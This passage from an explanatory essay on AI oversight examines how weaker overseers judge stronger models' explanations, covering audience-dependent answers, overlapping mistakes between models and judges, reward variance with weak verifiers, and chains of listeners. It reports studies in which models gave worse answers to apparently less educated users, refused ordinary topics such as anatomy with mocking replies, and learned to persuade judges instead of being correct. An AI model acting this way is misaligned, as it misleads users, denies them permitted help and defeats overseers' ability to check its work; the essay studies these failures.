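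Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding only the explanation that follows the chain of thought. The overseer is then less likely to either worsen or improve the reasoning.

### When a weaker listener gets a different answer

Simplifying an expert explanation should change its wording but not its content, but the two are hard to separate. A beginner who asks at what temperature water boils will probably be told 100°C, without the qualification that this applies at sea level. That answer is wrong in La Paz, high in the Andes, where water boils at about 88°C. A beginner is unlikely to know that the qualification is missing.

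A model may also change its answer because of who is asking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models on 817 questions about common misconceptions, in addition to science questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the prompt described a less educated user than when it described no user. The models may have been giving users the answers those users seemed likely to expect. But when the prompts used a different set of user biographies, which also varied the user's country, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such drop on these questions.

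When users seemed ignorant, Claude also withheld answers that it gave to other people. It refused to discuss subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power with some less educated users from Iran or Russia. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

The study dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The biographies were also rather stereotyped, which may have exaggerated the effect. Still, the experiment shows how a weak listener could do harm without judging anything. If the listener also rewards the model and can't tell that an answer is incomplete, training won't push the model to correct the problem.

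Lerner and Tetlock's research shows that people think more self-critically when they don't know their audience's views. This suggests that a developer could, as a precaution, avoid telling the model who will judge its work. That would make it harder for the model to adapt its answer to the judge's views, but also harder for it to write an explanation that suits its reader.

### When both make the same mistakes

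Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 problems wrong, and its overseer would get 30 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the overseer knows the right answer to about 14 of those 20 problems. If all 20 are among the overseer's 30 mistakes, it doesn't know the right answer to any of them. The overseer is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it will tend to approve the model's wrong answers.

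Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. In its simplest form, their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models agree on a problem if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of problems and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

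Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two broad sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. So using another company's leading model as the overseer may add less independence than it seems to.

Nine models also marked answers to hard questions without an answer key, and all of them tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Adjusting for accuracy weakened the connection between similarity and marks but didn't remove it for any judge.

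A third experiment is closer to learning from a weaker overseer. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, but the gains were smaller where the two models made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

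The smaller models had already trained on the tasks and averaged 79.2%, so they started out better than the larger model. They also supplied answers rather than listening to explanations. They helped because they got different questions right, which supports the earlier evidence that a listener's knowledge matters more than its weakness.

Goel and colleagues couldn't make a model less similar while keeping everything else the same, so none of this proves that similarity causes the harm. The trend across the 130 models comes from comparing models of similar accuracy, so it doesn't show that a much weaker model would share a strong model's mistakes. A weaker overseer could be more independent of the explainer, but a small model from the same family might still be similar to it.

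### When the listener cannot follow

A listener may also be too weak to give the model anything to learn from. Suppose it answers yes or no to each explanation, and the model earns 1 for yes and 0 for no. If p is the probability of a yes, then the variance of the reward, a measure of how much it differs between attempts, is:

variance = p(1 − p)

The variance is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. It is equally low for a listener that says yes 99% of the time.

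With the training method that Lee and colleagues used, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts earn the same reward. The table shows how often this happens with eight attempts, assuming the verdicts are independent.

| Chance of a yes | Variance | Chance that all eight verdicts match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% |

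If the listener says yes to 1% of attempts, the model learns nothing from 92% of its groups of attempts. Larger groups would help, but a group would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one yes. If the listener doesn't understand the explanations, that yes may be luck, and training will then reinforce whatever the attempt happened to contain.

High variance isn't enough either. A listener that decides by coin toss says yes half the time and produces the maximum variance, but its verdicts don't depend on the explanations. Variance only limits how much the model can learn, and how much it does learn depends on whether the listener says yes more often to better explanations.

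Either problem might help explain why training failed with the smallest verifier that Kirchner and colleagues tried. Weak models also have trouble judging graduate-level science, which suggests that clearer writing won't always be enough. Replacing the listener's yes-or-no judgment with a graded score would give the stronger model more to learn from, but only if the listener could tell the explanations apart.

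### Could a chain of listeners help?

As models become more capable than people, human judges may increasingly say no because nothing convinces them, or yes because nothing looks wrong. Their verdicts may also remain mixed but come to depend on tone, length or confidence. This would be harder to notice because the reward would still vary and would still rise during training. The model would be learning to persuade, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

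Developers could train a model only on problems that its overseer can still judge, and hope that good habits carry over to harder ones. They could also use a chain of listeners, in which the strongest model explains its work to a somewhat weaker one, which explains it to a weaker one still, until the explanation reaches a person. Each listener would then have to bridge only part of the capability gap.

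A chain of listeners catches more errors than a single listener only if the listeners make different mistakes. Suppose a solution has to convince all four listeners in a chain, and each listener accepts 95% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones.

| Listeners' mistakes | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 81% | 0.16% |
| Identical | 95% | 20% |

If the listeners' mistakes are unrelated, the chain stops nearly every wrong solution but also rejects about a fifth of the right ones. Four listeners do no better than one if they all make the same mistakes. Real models would fall somewhere in between. Results from Goel and colleagues suggest that mistakes could overlap most among the most capable models, at the top of the chain, where a person is least able to check.

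Each listener would also rewrite the explanation for the next, so the person at the end would be checking an argument several steps removed from the original. This is a more extreme version of the problem with Kim and Lee's translator.

Even a chain that worked well as a filter might do little for the strongest model's own reasoning, because that model would explain itself only to a listener almost as capable as itself. If explaining helped because the listener was weaker, the model that people most need to oversee would lose most of the benefit.
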